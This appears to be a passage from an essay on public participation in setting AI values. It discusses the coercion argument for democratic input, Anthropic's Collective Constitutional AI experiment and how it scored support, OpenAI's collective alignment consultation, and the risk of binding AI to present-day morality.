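Even among adults who accept that they are equals, it is unclear when an AI's goals need public approval. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for requiring it is that designing an AI without public involvement can amount to illegitimate coercion. For this argument to favour a democratic approach over an expert one, the AI's design must coerce its users, and do so illegitimately. A democratic process must also be able to justify the coercion, and experts must have no other way to prevent it. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's rules can often use another, so it may be an exaggeration to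 call those rules coercive. Coercion is much more plausible when an AI runs an economy. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input and safeguards against any one company's monopoly.

### Two public consultations

Two AI companies have asked the public how their chatbots should behave. In 2023, Anthropic worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. It built on constitutional AI, a training method that Conitzer and colleagues describe. People write a list of principles, and a language model uses it to revise its own answers and to judge which of two answers is better. Anthropic's researchers had compiled their first list themselves, in what they called "a fairly ad-hoc way".

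For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults voted online on proposed principles and could add their own. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on it did about as well on language and math tests as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories.

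The public supplied the statements, but the researchers chose how to measure support. They used a score that multiplies the levels of agreement in different opinion groups, much like the Nash product. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one accept a statement, it scores 0.18. If 60% of each group accept a different statement, it scores 0.36. The second statement ranks higher, although only 60% of all participants accept it, compared with 76% for the first. Many people would approve of protecting the smaller group this way, but a strict majoritarian would not.

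In 2025, for its collective alignment project, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to compare chatbot answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then checked their judgements against its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Their judgements mostly agreed with it. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and postponed or rejected other changes.

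Both projects were small, but they gave people outside the companies some influence. The companies still decided whom to invite, what to ask and what to do with the answers. Anthropic's experiment consulted only Americans about a technology that people use all over the world. OpenAI kept the right to refuse changes, which may have been wise in some cases, but it meant that the public had only an advisory role.

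A larger consultation with binding results would answer some of these criticisms, but it would increase the risk of tying AI too closely to present-day morality. Gabriel warns of this risk because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. A fair vote in a slave-owning society might have approved of slavery even if the enslaved could vote, as long as they were a minority. Designers could either let the AI follow such a vote, which puts fair procedure above the rights of the people who lost, or build in a safeguard against it, which means deciding in advance that some answers are wrong.
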